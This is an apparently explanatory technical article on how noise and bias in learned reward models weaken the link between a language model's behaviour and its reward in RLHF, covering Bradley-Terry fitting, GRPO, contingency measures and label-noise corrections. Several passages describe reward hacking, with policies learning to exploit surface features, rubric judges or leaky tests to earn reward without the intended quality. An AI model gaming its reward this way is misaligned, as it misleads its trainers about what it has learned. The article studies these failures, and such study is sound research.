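# How noise and bias in learned reward models loosen the link between behaviour and reward

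## How a learned reward model trains a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using rewards from a second model, called the reward model. Developers fit the reward model to human judgements about which of two answers is better. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. Training then shifts the language model towards responses that score higher. Researchers call the language model the policy because it defines a probability distribution over the possible responses to each prompt.

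Suppose a user asks whether 1900 was a leap year. One answer correctly says, "No. Century years are leap years only if 400 divides them." Another runs to three hundred words under bold headings, includes a table of leap years, and wrongly concludes that 1900 had 366 days because four divides it. If a reward model gives the short answer 1.2 and the long one 2.0, training on those scores makes the wrong answer more likely, because the policy receives no other information about an answer's quality. The trainers' intended outcome was a correct and useful answer, but they rewarded the wrong answer more. These scores are hypothetical, but the ordinary pipeline could easily produce ones like them.

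### From human labels to a score

A pretrained model merely continues whatever text it receives, so developers first fine-tune it, without any reward, on examples of questions followed by good answers. The RLHF Book, Nathan Lambert's online textbook, traces this step and the two that follow it to OpenAI's InstructGPT model of 2022. Developers usually keep a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model as the reference policy, which they use later to measure how far further training has moved the model.

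Next, a person compares two responses to a prompt and labels the better one, often on a scale of five or eight steps that runs from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. According to Lambert's chapter *Preference Data*, developers reduce even the eight-step scale to a binary choice before they fit the reward model. The record is therefore the same whether the labeller slightly or strongly preferred the chosen answer. The label also shows only which of the two answers the labeller preferred, and both may be wrong.

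Developers train reward models on human judgements because nobody can write down a formula for helpfulness, and because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. But these labels are expensive. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000 for weekly batches over perhaps six weeks, and expects the buyer to discard a larger share of the early batches than of the late ones. The labels cover only a small part of what people ask, so the reward model has to extrapolate to responses that nobody has judged.

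A reward model of the classic kind is itself a language model with an added output layer that produces one number, as Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of learning from rewards, describes it. The link between its scores and the labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula of 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that a person prefers response A to response B is then

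P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)]))

Developers fit the reward model by adjusting its parameters to make the choices people made as probable as possible. They do this by minimising −log P(chosen preferred to rejected), averaged over all the labelled pairs. Two answers with equal scores each have a probability of one half of being preferred. In the leap-year example, the score gap of 0.8 gives the long, wrong answer a probability of 69%.

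The formula can also be used in reverse, to find the gap in scores that best fits the labellers' choices. If 69 of every 100 labellers who saw such a pair picked the long answer, that gap is 0.8, so the reward model may have predicted its labels well. Labellers in a hurry may have picked the answer that seemed more thorough without looking up the rule for century years. Or the labels may have been sound and the error may have come from the fitting, because longer answers happened to be better in most of the training pairs and the model applied that pattern to a case where it fails. One cannot tell from the score alone which happened.

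The formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Adding five to the score of every response to the leap-year question would change none of the probabilities. The labels therefore do not determine the overall level of the scores for a prompt, and a score of 2.0 has meaning only relative to other scores for the same prompt.

### From the score to the policy

Developers then feed prompts to the policy, sample its responses and score each one with the reward model instead of asking people. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA sampled 4,096 responses at every step of the main training stage, 16 for each of 256 prompts.

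A policy-gradient method then raises the log-probability of each sampled response in proportion to its advantage, or lowers it if the advantage is negative. The advantage is the response's reward minus a baseline, which represents the policy's typical reward. The common methods differ mostly in how they compute the baseline. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains another network to predict it, and clips each update to limit how far one step moves the policy. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the average reward of the others. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) subtracts the average reward of the whole group of responses to a prompt, then divides by the group's standard deviation.

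Suppose the policy produces four responses to the leap-year question: the short correct answer twice, with a reward of 1.2 each time, the long wrong one at 2.0, and a long correct one at 2.4. The average reward is 1.7. Under GRPO, each short correct answer gets an advantage of −0.96, the long wrong one +0.58 and the long correct one +1.35. The update therefore makes the long wrong answer more likely and the short correct one less likely. Correctness raises the reward of a long answer by 0.4, but length and layout raise the reward of a correct answer by 1.2. Length and layout are surface features, which can change while the substance of an answer stays the same. The GRPO formula in *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese developer Z.ai, gives every token of a response the same advantage, so the false conclusion in the long answer gets as much credit as the table above it.

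OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a real but harmless case of a surface feature earning reward in this way. To find out why its models had begun to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins, OpenAI compared outputs from the same training task with and without the two words. One reward, designed to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, scored the outputs with the creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI calls it only a "reward signal", so it may not have been a model fitted to human preferences, and no wrong answer was scored above a right one. Still, as in the leap-year example, a small, steady difference in score, repeated over very many samples, became a trait of the model.

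The full objective has one more term. Developers look for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first part of the training objective is the expected score over the training prompts and the policy's own responses. The second is a penalty equal to a coefficient β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from a reference policy. This divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], where π is the policy and π_ref is the reference policy. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that the reference policy would rarely give. A larger β penalises the policy more for moving away from the reference policy.

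Developers add the KL penalty because the score is only a proxy, and they have least reason to trust it for responses unlike any that labellers judged. The penalty discourages both good and bad departures from the reference model. Some training runs omit it. For example, to speed up improvement, Z.ai removed it from the reasoning stage of GLM-5, where graders mark responses only as correct or incorrect.

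### Reward models in 2026

RLHF dominated post-training, the work done on a model after pretraining, in the months after ChatGPT appeared, but it is now one component among several. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable or rubric-graded rewards as a standard stage. A verifiable reward comes from a program that compares the final answer with a known solution or runs tests on code. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as the RLHF objective with a verification function in place of the reward model. For the leap-year question, a checker that reads the final yes or no gives every correct answer 1 and every wrong one 0, regardless of layout.

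Most requests to a chatbot have no single correct answer against which to check the reply. The RLHF Book compares two replies to "How can I improve my sleep quality?" An early model's reply is one sentence recommending a regular bedtime, no late caffeine and a dark room. The more recent style uses headings and a numbered list of quick improvements, and ends with a rule of thumb. Neither is wrong, and which is better depends on the reader. Developers still use learned rewards for requests like this, though now in rather different ways.

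The open recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026) still uses the classic arrangement, with an RLHF stage for open-ended quality because no deterministic verifier exists for it. The reward is the score from a publicly available model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, minus a penalty that grows linearly with length, which offsets any bonus the scores give to long answers. The training prompts come from HH-RLHF, a well-known preference dataset, but the run does not use the dataset's human labels. All the human judgement in the reward therefore reaches the policy through a reward model that somebody else trained.

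Other systems use a generative reward model, a language model that writes out an assessment rather than only emitting a number. NVIDIA trained one for Nemotron 3 Super on human preference data, used it throughout a main stage spanning 21 training environments, and then ran a separate RLHF stage at the end. (The algorithm was GRPO, so Wu's remark that GRPO avoids the reward model is too broad. It only removes the need for PPO's extra baseline network.) For *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the Chinese company StepFun used rule checkers and model-based verifiers where it could, and for other tasks a generative reward model that compares each response with a fixed reference answer. StepFun fitted that model to preference pairs with a loss much like the one for scalar reward models. Both generative models were trained on the same kind of data as scalar ones.

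DeepSeek has gone further and, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), given up scalar reward models altogether. It uses rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, it uses rubrics, which are written criteria for what a good response must contain, and the policy network itself acts as the generative reward model, learning to judge and to answer at the same time. In DeepSeek's assessment of its own system, this approach needs only a minimal set of human annotations and gives highly robust scores.

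Rubrics may not solve the problem. They make the criteria explicit, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that the reward then depends strongly on the quality of the model that applies them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that training optimises the policy to pass the rubric as the judge applies it, and that the rubric only approximates what its writers wanted. In its experiments, even with a stronger verifier, judges given the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model as it was before training.

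Z.ai combined rules, outcome reward models and generative reward models to train GLM-5. By its account, rules are precise but cover only what can be expressed as a rule. Outcome reward models, which score a finished response as a whole, give steady signals, but a policy can more easily exploit them through superficial patterns. Generative reward models are harder to exploit this way, but their judgements vary more. This account rests more on engineering judgement than on measurement. If it is right, replacing an outcome reward model with a generative one trades some consistent error for some random error, and the two kinds of error affect a policy differently.

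Frontier laboratories also still use human preferences. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) lists "preference selection" among the tasks given to crowd workers, and its *Training Data Summary* (2026) includes preference data used during reinforcement learning. Neither document explains how Anthropic turns the preferences into a reward. Lambert adds that the balance of human and AI-generated labels used for the latest models is unknown. Laboratories can also use preference models before reinforcement learning starts. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA used a generative reward model to pick the best of several candidate answers to each chat prompt, and the picks became examples for the supervised stage. Learned rewards probably guide a smaller share of training than they did in 2023, but they guide the part where nobody can simply look up whether an answer is right.

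### Contingency and schedules of reward

Psychologists who study animal learning call the link between behaviour and reward "contingency". It is the degree to which the chance or size of a reward depends on what the learner does. If a rat gets food only when it presses a lever, the contingency is strong. If the same amount of food arrives whether or not the rat presses, there is no contingency.

In the leap-year example, the score depends a little on correctness and a lot on length and layout. Two kinds of labelling error can cause this. Random mistakes by labellers pull the fitted scores closer together, so reward depends less on anything the policy does. If labellers consistently favour long answers, reward still depends strongly on what the policy does, but on the length of its answers rather than their correctness.

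The same psychologists sort rewards by schedule. On a ratio schedule, reward comes after a number of responses, such as ten presses on average, so an animal that presses twice as fast earns twice as much. On an interval schedule, reward goes to the first response after some time has passed, such as a minute, so an animal that already presses briskly earns hardly anything extra by doubling its rate.

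The difference matters because, on a long-held view in the field, a weak link between responding and reward favours habit over the pursuit of a goal. An animal acting from habit keeps pressing a lever even when it no longer wants the food, and interval schedules are the standard way to produce this behaviour. The questions for a policy that learns from a reward model are how weak the link is between the substance of its responses and the reward they earn, and whether the link is weak in the same way as under an interval schedule.

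## How to measure the dependence of reward on the intended outcome

To find out how weakly reward depends on the substance of a response, it helps to write the score as a sum:

r(x, y) = a·q(x, y) + b·s(x, y) + c(x) + ε(x, y)

Here q measures how well response y achieves the intended outcome for prompt x, and s measures its surface features, such as length. The weights a and b are the changes in score per unit of q and s. The prompt offset c(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, and the remainder ε is the part of the score that the other terms don't explain.

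With an offset of 0.8, the gains already worked out for correctness (0.4) and for length with layout (1.2) account exactly for every leap-year score. A short wrong answer, which the policy never produced, would therefore score 0.8.

The term a·q trains the policy to do what the trainers want. The term b·s trains it just as reliably to produce the surface feature. If the baseline is the average reward for the prompt, subtracting it removes the offset, which then has no effect on the policy. Because preference labels don't determine the offset, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in their statistical account *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, advise either normalising the scores or reading them only as comparisons. The effect of the remainder depends on whether it follows a pattern the policy can learn.

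The split depends on what counts as substance. If a longer explanation helps the reader, some of the reward for length should be attributed to q. The weight b should cover only the reward that length adds when the substance stays the same.

### Fixed error and random error

A frozen reward model gives the same text the same score every time. If the policy produces the long wrong answer ten times, it gets 2.0 each time, and averaging the ten scores doesn't reduce the error. A generative reward model's verdict on the same answer can vary from call to call, and averaging reduces that part of the error, but not any bias that all the calls share.

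*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines the two kinds of error for checkers that mark responses right or wrong. The probability of a random error depends only on whether the response is right, so random error rates stay constant during training. Systematic error is a function of the prompt and the response, and its rates can change as the policy learns to trigger or avoid it.

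By this definition, all the error in a frozen reward model is systematic, even error that began as random mistakes by labellers, because those mistakes no longer vary from draw to draw once developers have fitted the model. The error can still look like noise across many prompts. If the model overrates one phrase in an answer about calendars and underrates another in a recipe, the two errors push the policy in unrelated directions, and thousands of such errors mostly cancel. They stop cancelling when they share a feature that the policy can produce at will, such as headings or tables.

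Even error that averages zero can do harm, because training selects for high scores. Liu and his co-authors write the true utility of a response as its learned score plus an error, and point out that what matters is the error at the response the optimiser picks. Suppose a hundred responses are equally good and the reward model's errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. The response with the highest score will be overrated by about 1.25 on average. (Liu and his co-authors describe the dangerous errors as large and positive, but by their own definition, utility minus score, an overrated response has a negative error.)

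### Contingency when reward is given or withheld

The simplest case is a checker that either rewards a response or does not. The natural measure of contingency is then

ΔP = P(reward given a good response) − P(reward given a bad response)

If a checker rewards 80% of good responses and 30% of bad ones, ΔP is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. A ΔP of 1 means that reward depends only on whether the response is good, and 0 means that the checker rewards good and bad responses equally often.

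Psychologists use the same measure for animals and people. *Impaired awareness of action-outcome contingency and causality during healthy ageing* defines it as the probability of an outcome given an action minus its probability without the action, and *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* calls it the standard measure. The comparison is slightly different for a policy because it always responds to its prompt, while a rat can leave the lever alone. The alternative to a good response is therefore a bad one.

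ΔP is also a standard measure of a checker's quality. A checker's true-positive rate is the share of good responses it accepts, and its false-positive rate is the share of bad responses it accepts. The first rate minus the second is Youden's index, J, which Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe as the checker's net discriminative power. Powers (2020), in *Evaluation*, calls it informedness and equates it with a psychological measure written ΔP′. He keeps plain ΔP for the reverse calculation, which starts from the verdict and estimates how likely the response is to be good. The name depends on which variable is the cue. For a learner, the response is the cue and the reward follows, so the learner's ΔP is the checker's J.

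*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, shows why this difference matters for training. If errors depend only on whether a response is good, the expected reward is the false-positive rate plus J times the intended reward (1 for a good response, 0 for a bad one). In the example, every response gets an expected reward of 0.3, and a good one gets another 0.5. The baseline removes the 0.3, just as it removes a prompt offset, and leaves a signal half as strong as a perfect checker's.

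A checker can have high accuracy even when its reward does not depend at all on whether the response is good. If one response in ten is good, a checker that rejects everything is 90% accurate, but its ΔP is zero.

### Slope and correlation

Powers shows that J is the slope of the line that best predicts the verdict from the truth. Unlike J, the correlation between verdict and truth depends on how common good responses are. For the checker that rewards 80% of good responses and 30% of bad ones, the correlation is 0.50 if half the responses are good, but 0.31 if only one in ten is. In the second case, 77% of the rewarded responses are bad, although J is still 0.5.

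The training method determines which of the two measures matters. If the method only subtracts the average reward, the gap between the average advantages of good and bad responses equals the slope. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the reward, and Rad and colleagues show that the gap is then J divided by that standard deviation. With one good response in ten, the gap is 3.33 for a perfect checker and 1.05 for the checker in the example. The ratio of the second gap to the first, 0.31, is the correlation between the example checker's reward and the intended outcome.

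Slope and correlation also work for graded scores. The slope is how much the score rises per unit of quality, and the squared correlation is the share of the variance in scores that a linear fit on quality explains. Both should be calculated within a prompt, because scores pooled across prompts can correlate with quality even when the reward model cannot tell apart two answers to the same prompt. This happens when easy prompts have both better answers and higher offsets.

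The reward model in the leap-year example gives 1.2 to a short correct answer, 0.8 to a short wrong one, 2.4 to a long correct one and 2.0 to a long wrong one. In a set with one answer of each kind, the slope of score on correctness is 0.4 and the correlation between them is 0.32, so correctness accounts for 10% of the variation in scores and length for the other 90%. But the policy in the earlier example produced the short correct answer twice and each long answer once. In that set, the slope is −0.4 and the correlation is −0.33. The same reward model adds 0.4 for correctness in both sets, but the sign changes because the only wrong answer in the second set was long. Contingency therefore depends on both the reward model and the policy.

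### From ranking accuracy to correlation

Developers mostly report ranking accuracy, the share of response pairs that the reward model puts in the same order as a reference judgement. An accuracy of 0.5 is what guessing gives. If quality and score are jointly normally distributed within a prompt, accuracy converts to correlation by the formula

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(correlation) / π

The formula has a geometric derivation. Each pair of responses to a prompt is a point on a plot of the difference in their quality against the difference in their scores. The reward model ranks the pair correctly when both differences have the same sign, which puts the point in the upper-right or lower-left quarter. With no correlation, the points spread evenly in all directions once both axes have the same scale, and half of them fall in those two quarters. Correlation stretches the cloud along the diagonal.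 Rescaling the plot to make the cloud round again widens the angle of each of the two quarters from π/2 to π/2 + arcsin(correlation). Adding the two angles and dividing by the full circle, 2π, gives the formula.

The same result follows from combining two statistical formulas. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) shows that Kendall's tau, a common measure of rank agreement, is twice the pairwise accuracy minus one. *Generation and Simulation of Synthetic Datasets with Copulas* (2022) gives tau for normal variables as 2/π times the arcsine of their correlation.

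| Ranking accuracy | Correlation | Share of score variation that follows quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.587 | 0.27 | 7% |
| 0.66 | 0.48 | 23% |
| 0.75 | 0.71 | 50% |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 90% |

The values 0.66 and 0.587 come from an experiment with reward models in RLHF. A reward model with an accuracy of 0.66 is right about two thirds of the time, but on these assumptions more than three quarters of the variation in its scores is unrelated to quality.

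The assumption of normality can fail. In the set with one leap-year answer of each kind, the reward model correctly orders three of the four pairs that contain a correct and a wrong answer. The formula would convert that accuracy of 0.75 into a correlation of 0.71, but the true correlation is 0.32. Neither variable is close to normally distributed here, because correctness takes only two values and length splits the scores into two clusters.

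Milder departures from normality affect the conversion less. *High Dimensional Semiparametric Gaussian Copula Graphical Models* (2012) shows that it still holds if the scores are increasing transformations of normal variables, but it then gives the correlation of those underlying variables, not of the raw scores. The conversion also holds for elliptical distributions, a wider family that includes the normal. However, *ROCKET* (2015) shows that members of this family with the same tau can differ in how closely their extreme values go together. Two reward models could therefore have the same overall accuracy but differ in how well they identify the best responses, which are the ones training favours.

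Ranking accuracy also ignores the size of the reward gap. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) criticises ranking accuracy for treating every wrong ranking as equally harmful, when some are harmless to policy-gradient training and a few help it. Versions of the measure that weight errors by their harm usually predicted the trained model's performance better, though the predictions were sometimes still weak.

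### What random flips cost

Suppose a checker is perfect except that it randomly reverses each verdict with probability e. A good response then earns reward with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so the gap in expected reward is 1 − 2e. At e = 0.2, the gap is 0.6.

If noise flips a binary reward with probability e, a response that would have earned the reward with probability p earns it with probability e + (1 − 2e)p. This rises with p as long as e is below one half, so the response most likely to earn the reward without noise is also the most likely to earn it with noise.

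If rewards are flipped with probability e, training needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many samples to recover the original ratio of signal to noise, because sampling error falls with the square root of the number of samples. That is 2.8 times as many at e = 0.2 and 25 times at e = 0.4. This estimate assumes that the flips do not change the overall spread of the rewards, which is true when half the responses are good. If only one in ten is good, flips at e = 0.2 also widen the spread, and the multiplier rises to about 5.9. In general, the multiplier is one divided by the squared correlation between reward and quality.

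In Rad and colleagues' model of training, noise that leaves J positive slows learning without changing its direction. If J is zero, the policy drifts, and if J is negative, bad responses become more common. The slowdown from noise is more than a constant factor. With a perfect checker, the share of bad responses eventually falls in inverse proportion to the square of training time. If the checker wrongly rejects even a small fixed share of good responses, the share of bad responses falls only in inverse proportion to time.

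Gupta and Joshi note that slower learning can also mean a worse result when training has a fixed budget or a KL penalty. Shrinking every expected reward gap to 0.6 of its size has the same effect on the best attainable policy as keeping the gaps and raising the KL coefficient β by two thirds. The responses are still ranked in the same order, but the best attainable policy stays closer to the reference policy.

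This arithmetic does not apply to systematic error. In one experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the checker wrongly accepted answers that were numerically close to the right one. Its false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 within about 50 training steps, after which almost every response earned the reward and J was close to zero. J measured at the start of training would not have predicted this.

### Whose responses, and which truth

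Accuracy is always measured on some set of response pairs. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) includes that set in its definition of accuracy, because in RLHF the reward model scores only the current policy's responses to the training prompts. A benchmark made of other models' responses may give a misleading figure. In the appendix to *RewardBench 2* (2025), for example, eight strong reward models in the on-policy group had benchmark scores from 55.5 to 68.5. The policies trained on them with PPO all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the best policy came from the reward model with the lowest benchmark score.

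The figure can also go out of date during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that, without reference answers, correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% from a stronger one. A single average can also hide problems. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied training on software tests that let some faulty programs through. Performance on held-out tests stayed within the margin set in advance, yet nearly half of the reward that leaked through the weak tests went to programs with real bugs, mostly on a few predictable tasks. It is safer to measure contingency for each prompt and to repeat the measurement as the policy changes.

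All of these measures also need a value for q, the intended reward, which nobody observes directly. Gupta and Joshi call the intended reward "already a choice". A lucky guess counts as good if q stands for a correct final answer, but it is a false positive if q stands for sound reasoning. The reference used for q can also be wrong. On the MBPP programming exercises, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that a stricter suite rejected, but inspection showed that only about half of those accepted programs were faulty. For open-ended responses, researchers often use another model as the reference, as *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) does with its "golden" reward model.

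A flawed reference can bias the measurement either way. If its errors are independent and random, contingency looks weaker than it is. For example, when half the responses are good, a reference that is wrong 10% of the time reduces a true ΔP of 0.6 to a measured 0.48. But if the reference shares the reward model's biases, contingency looks stronger than it is. This is a real danger with AI judges, since Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier judges together provide only about as much information as two independent votes. A reference judge that also favours headings and tables would rank the long wrong leap-year answer above the short correct one, and so count the reward model's mistake as a correct ranking.

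## Disagreement and error in human preference labels

People often disagree about which of two answers is better, and the same person may choose differently a few days later. A reward model learns from these choices. How much wrong labels damage the model depends on both how many there are and whether the errors favour a particular kind of answer.

### How often labellers agree

Labellers in early RLHF projects agreed with each other about three-quarters of the time. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites 73% agreement for InstructGPT's general instructions and 76% for an earlier project on summaries. *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 20% to 30% of the labels are wrong in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 2022 dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates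 39% for the same dataset.

Agreement is slightly higher in some recent datasets. For *LegalRewardBench* (2026), labellers followed a rubric and agreed about 80% of the time in a double-blind check of 5% of the 1,331 pairs. Labellers also agreed close to 80% of the time on 300 samples for *TaP* (2025), a system that generates preference data automatically.

MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons, each labelled by two crowdworkers and two experts. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), the labellers came from a pool of 227, and the experts had graduate degrees in the relevant field. Yet *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the comparisons. That figure appears to count a tie as a third possible answer, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. Jha also compared the researchers who built the MT-Bench benchmark with its recruited experts, using 246 comparisons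 on which the members of each group agreed with one another. The two groups gave different verdicts on 30.5% of these and named opposite winners on 8.5%.

People also disagree with their own earlier choices. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They were more consistent when they had first called one answer much better (73.9%) than when they had called it slightly better (58.6%).

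If each comparison has a settled right answer and each labeller independently gets it wrong with probability e, the probability that two labellers agree, either because both are right or because both are wrong, is (1 − e)² + e². Agreement of 80% then implies an error rate of 11%, 73% implies 16%, and 68% implies 20%. An error rate of 39%, the higher estimate for HH-RLHF, would mean agreement of only 52%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. HH-RLHF may contain many close calls, since Shen and colleagues found its paired responses more alike than those in another dataset, UltraFeedback. Alternatively, the estimate may count some labels as errors only because they differ from another judge's.

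### Slips, close calls, tastes and false beliefs

Some disagreement comes from slips, as when a labeller misreads an answer or stops paying attention. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of its 972 main judgements because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. Slips depend little on what the answers contain, so they are the closest to random label flips.

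Close calls are different because they need not involve any error. If two answers are almost equally good, a 55–45 split among labellers accurately records how close they are, and the Bradley-Terry formula rightly turns it into a small reward gap. But close calls may not explain most disagreement. In MultiPref, the majority verdicts of experts and crowdworkers differed about half the time, whether the two models that wrote the answers were close in quality or far apart. (A strong model and a weak one can still give equally good answers to an easy question.)

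People may also disagree because they want different things. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two suitable replies to the same person, one offering practical help and the other empathy. It defines the practical reply as the true preference and treats a vote for empathy as noise, even though the choice is a matter of taste.

Differences in taste are hard to distinguish from labelling errors. On the 2,885 MultiPref items where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too, the two groups picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Jha takes this as evidence against treating annotators as noisy measures of one underlying quantity. But if all four labellers had the same taste and each independently erred on 20% of binary choices, the two groups would pick opposite winners on 11% of such items, so the 9.2% alone doesn't show that experts and crowdworkers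 want different things.

Labellers can also be wrong about the facts. Someone who thinks every fourth year is a leap year will consistently prefer an answer that says 1900 was one, and so will anyone else with the same belief. Their agreement would make the labels look reliable, and an error rate estimated from that agreement would be too low.

### Beliefs about what the model can do

A labeller's choice may also depend on what they think the model can do. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road suits a perfect driver but not a clumsy one, so a labeller who overestimates the car's skill may teach it to take the cliff road.

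Standard preference models assume that people judge a clip either by its visible rewards or by how good its actions would be for an agent that behaves perfectly afterwards. Dandekar and colleagues keep the Bradley-Terry form but replace the perfect agent with the one the labeller imagines. In a simple setting with noiseless labels, they prove that the resulting loss in expected return is at most δ/(1 − γ), where δ is the largest gap between the labeller's estimate of an action's value and the ideal estimate, and γ is the discount applied to later rewards.

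They tested the idea on a simulated agent crossing a grid with cliffs. When the agent moved at random half the time, labels from a simulated labeller who knew this led to an average return of −7.36, compared with −8.45 from a labeller who assumed the agent had perfect control. But when the agent moved at random only 10% of the time, the labeller who assumed perfect control produced the better policy, with a return of 3.11 compared with 1.47.

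They also showed people 15 pairs of driving videos, one faster and one more cautious, and asked them to choose between the two. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it crash, and a control group watched neither. Among the 138 people in the analysis, those who had seen the crash favoured caution more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis also used only answers given with extreme confidence, from the 146 of 259 participants who passed the quality checks. This is modest evidence about driving, not text. If the effect carries over to text, showing every labeller the same flattering demonstration would bias the whole dataset in one direction.

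### What random flips do to the fitted reward

Suppose that 90% of careful labellers would prefer the short correct leap-year answer to the long wrong one, but random flips reverse 20% of the labels. The short answer then wins with probability

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap is log[P / (1 − P)], so it falls from log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 to log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the general form of this result. The short answer still scores higher, as it would at any flip rate below one half.

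At a flip rate of 0.2, large gaps lose a bigger share of their size than small ones:

| True preference | True gap | Observed preference | Fitted gap | Share of gap kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 59% |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 56% |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.74 | 1.05 | 48% |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.794 | 1.35 | 29% |

Even if every careful labeller preferred the same answer, the fitted difference in reward between the two answers could not exceed log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. The reward model therefore penalises a blatant mistake only slightly more than a moderate one.

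These figures are exact only when each pair is fitted separately. If A beats B and B beats C with a true preference of 0.9 each, the two fitted gaps add up to 2.09, but fitting A against C directly, with labels flipped at the same rate, gives a gap of only 1.34. A reward model gives each response a single score, so it cannot match all three gaps.

Wang and colleagues reverse the shrinkage with a modified training loss. With a = e/(1 − e), their formula turns a fitted gap g back into the true gap:

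log[(exp(g) − a) / (1 − a·exp(g))]

At e = 0.2, this correction turns 1.05 back into 2.20. But a developer rarely knows the flip rate, so Wang and colleagues treat a as a setting to tune. A developer also can't infer the flip rate from the labels on one pair, because a true preference of 0.9 with 20% flips produces the same data as a true preference of 0.74 with no flips. If there were no flips, the correction would double a gap that was already right.

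### Errors that depend on the answer

Some biases in the labels do not favour any particular kind of answer. For example, a tired labeller who keeps picking whichever answer comes first adds only random noise, provided that the answers appear in random order. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves a more general version of this equivalence. Random ordering does not turn biases towards an answer's content into random noise. Lambert lists several of these, including a preference for long or flattering answers and "prefix bias", in which the opening of an answer has too much influence on the choice.

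Such errors can reverse the order of two scores. In the original leap-year example, 69% of labellers chose the long wrong answer. If 90% of careful labellers would have chosen the short one, the error rate on that pair must be 74%. The average error rate over the dataset could still be 20%, with most pairs below that.

More than half of the labels in a preference dataset can be wrong. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) studied two datasets of human preferences for robot-hand tasks and found that 55% of the labels in one and 60% in the other contradicted the true reward. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), the 20% of the data with the weakest preferences harmed the reward model. Reversing those labels improved its validation results, which suggests that more than half of them were wrong.

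The *CleanRM* analysis deals with approvals and rejections of single responses instead of choices between two. It gives each prompt and response x two error rates. The rate μ(x) is the chance that a response deserving approval gets a rejection, and ν(x) is the chance that one deserving rejection gets an approval. If p(x) is the true probability of approval, the observed probability is

(1 − μ(x) − ν(x))·p(x) + ν(x)

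Suppose careful judges would approve a plain answer 80% of the time and a polished one 60% of the time. Ordinary labellers reject the plain answer in 40% of the cases where it deserves approval, and approve the polished one in 30% of the cases where it doesn't. Observed approval is then 48% for the plain answer and 72% for the polished one, so the order reverses even though both error rates are below one half.

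Pan and colleagues prove in their first theorem that the expected loss on noisy labels equals the loss on clean labels plus an extra term. This term is the average of each sample's error rate times the difference between its loss on the wrong label and its loss on the right one. If a sample's error rate is high enough, the extra term dominates and the reward model learns the wrong label.

The correction first estimates the two rates, μ and ν, for each sample. Noisy labels alone are generally not enough to identify them, so Pan and colleagues also use a small set of clean labels. A small network predicts the rates, and inverting the formula above then gives an estimate of the true label. In the example, (0.72 − 0.3)/0.7 = 0.6, which recovers the polished answer's original 60%. Training adjusts the network until the responses and recovered labels, taken together, resemble the clean set. Optimal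 transport measures this resemblance by the least total movement needed to turn one set of points into the other.

A second step reweights the reward model's loss with these rates. Another theorem guarantees that the corrected loss equals the clean loss on average if the rates are correct and μ and ν sum to less than one for every sample.

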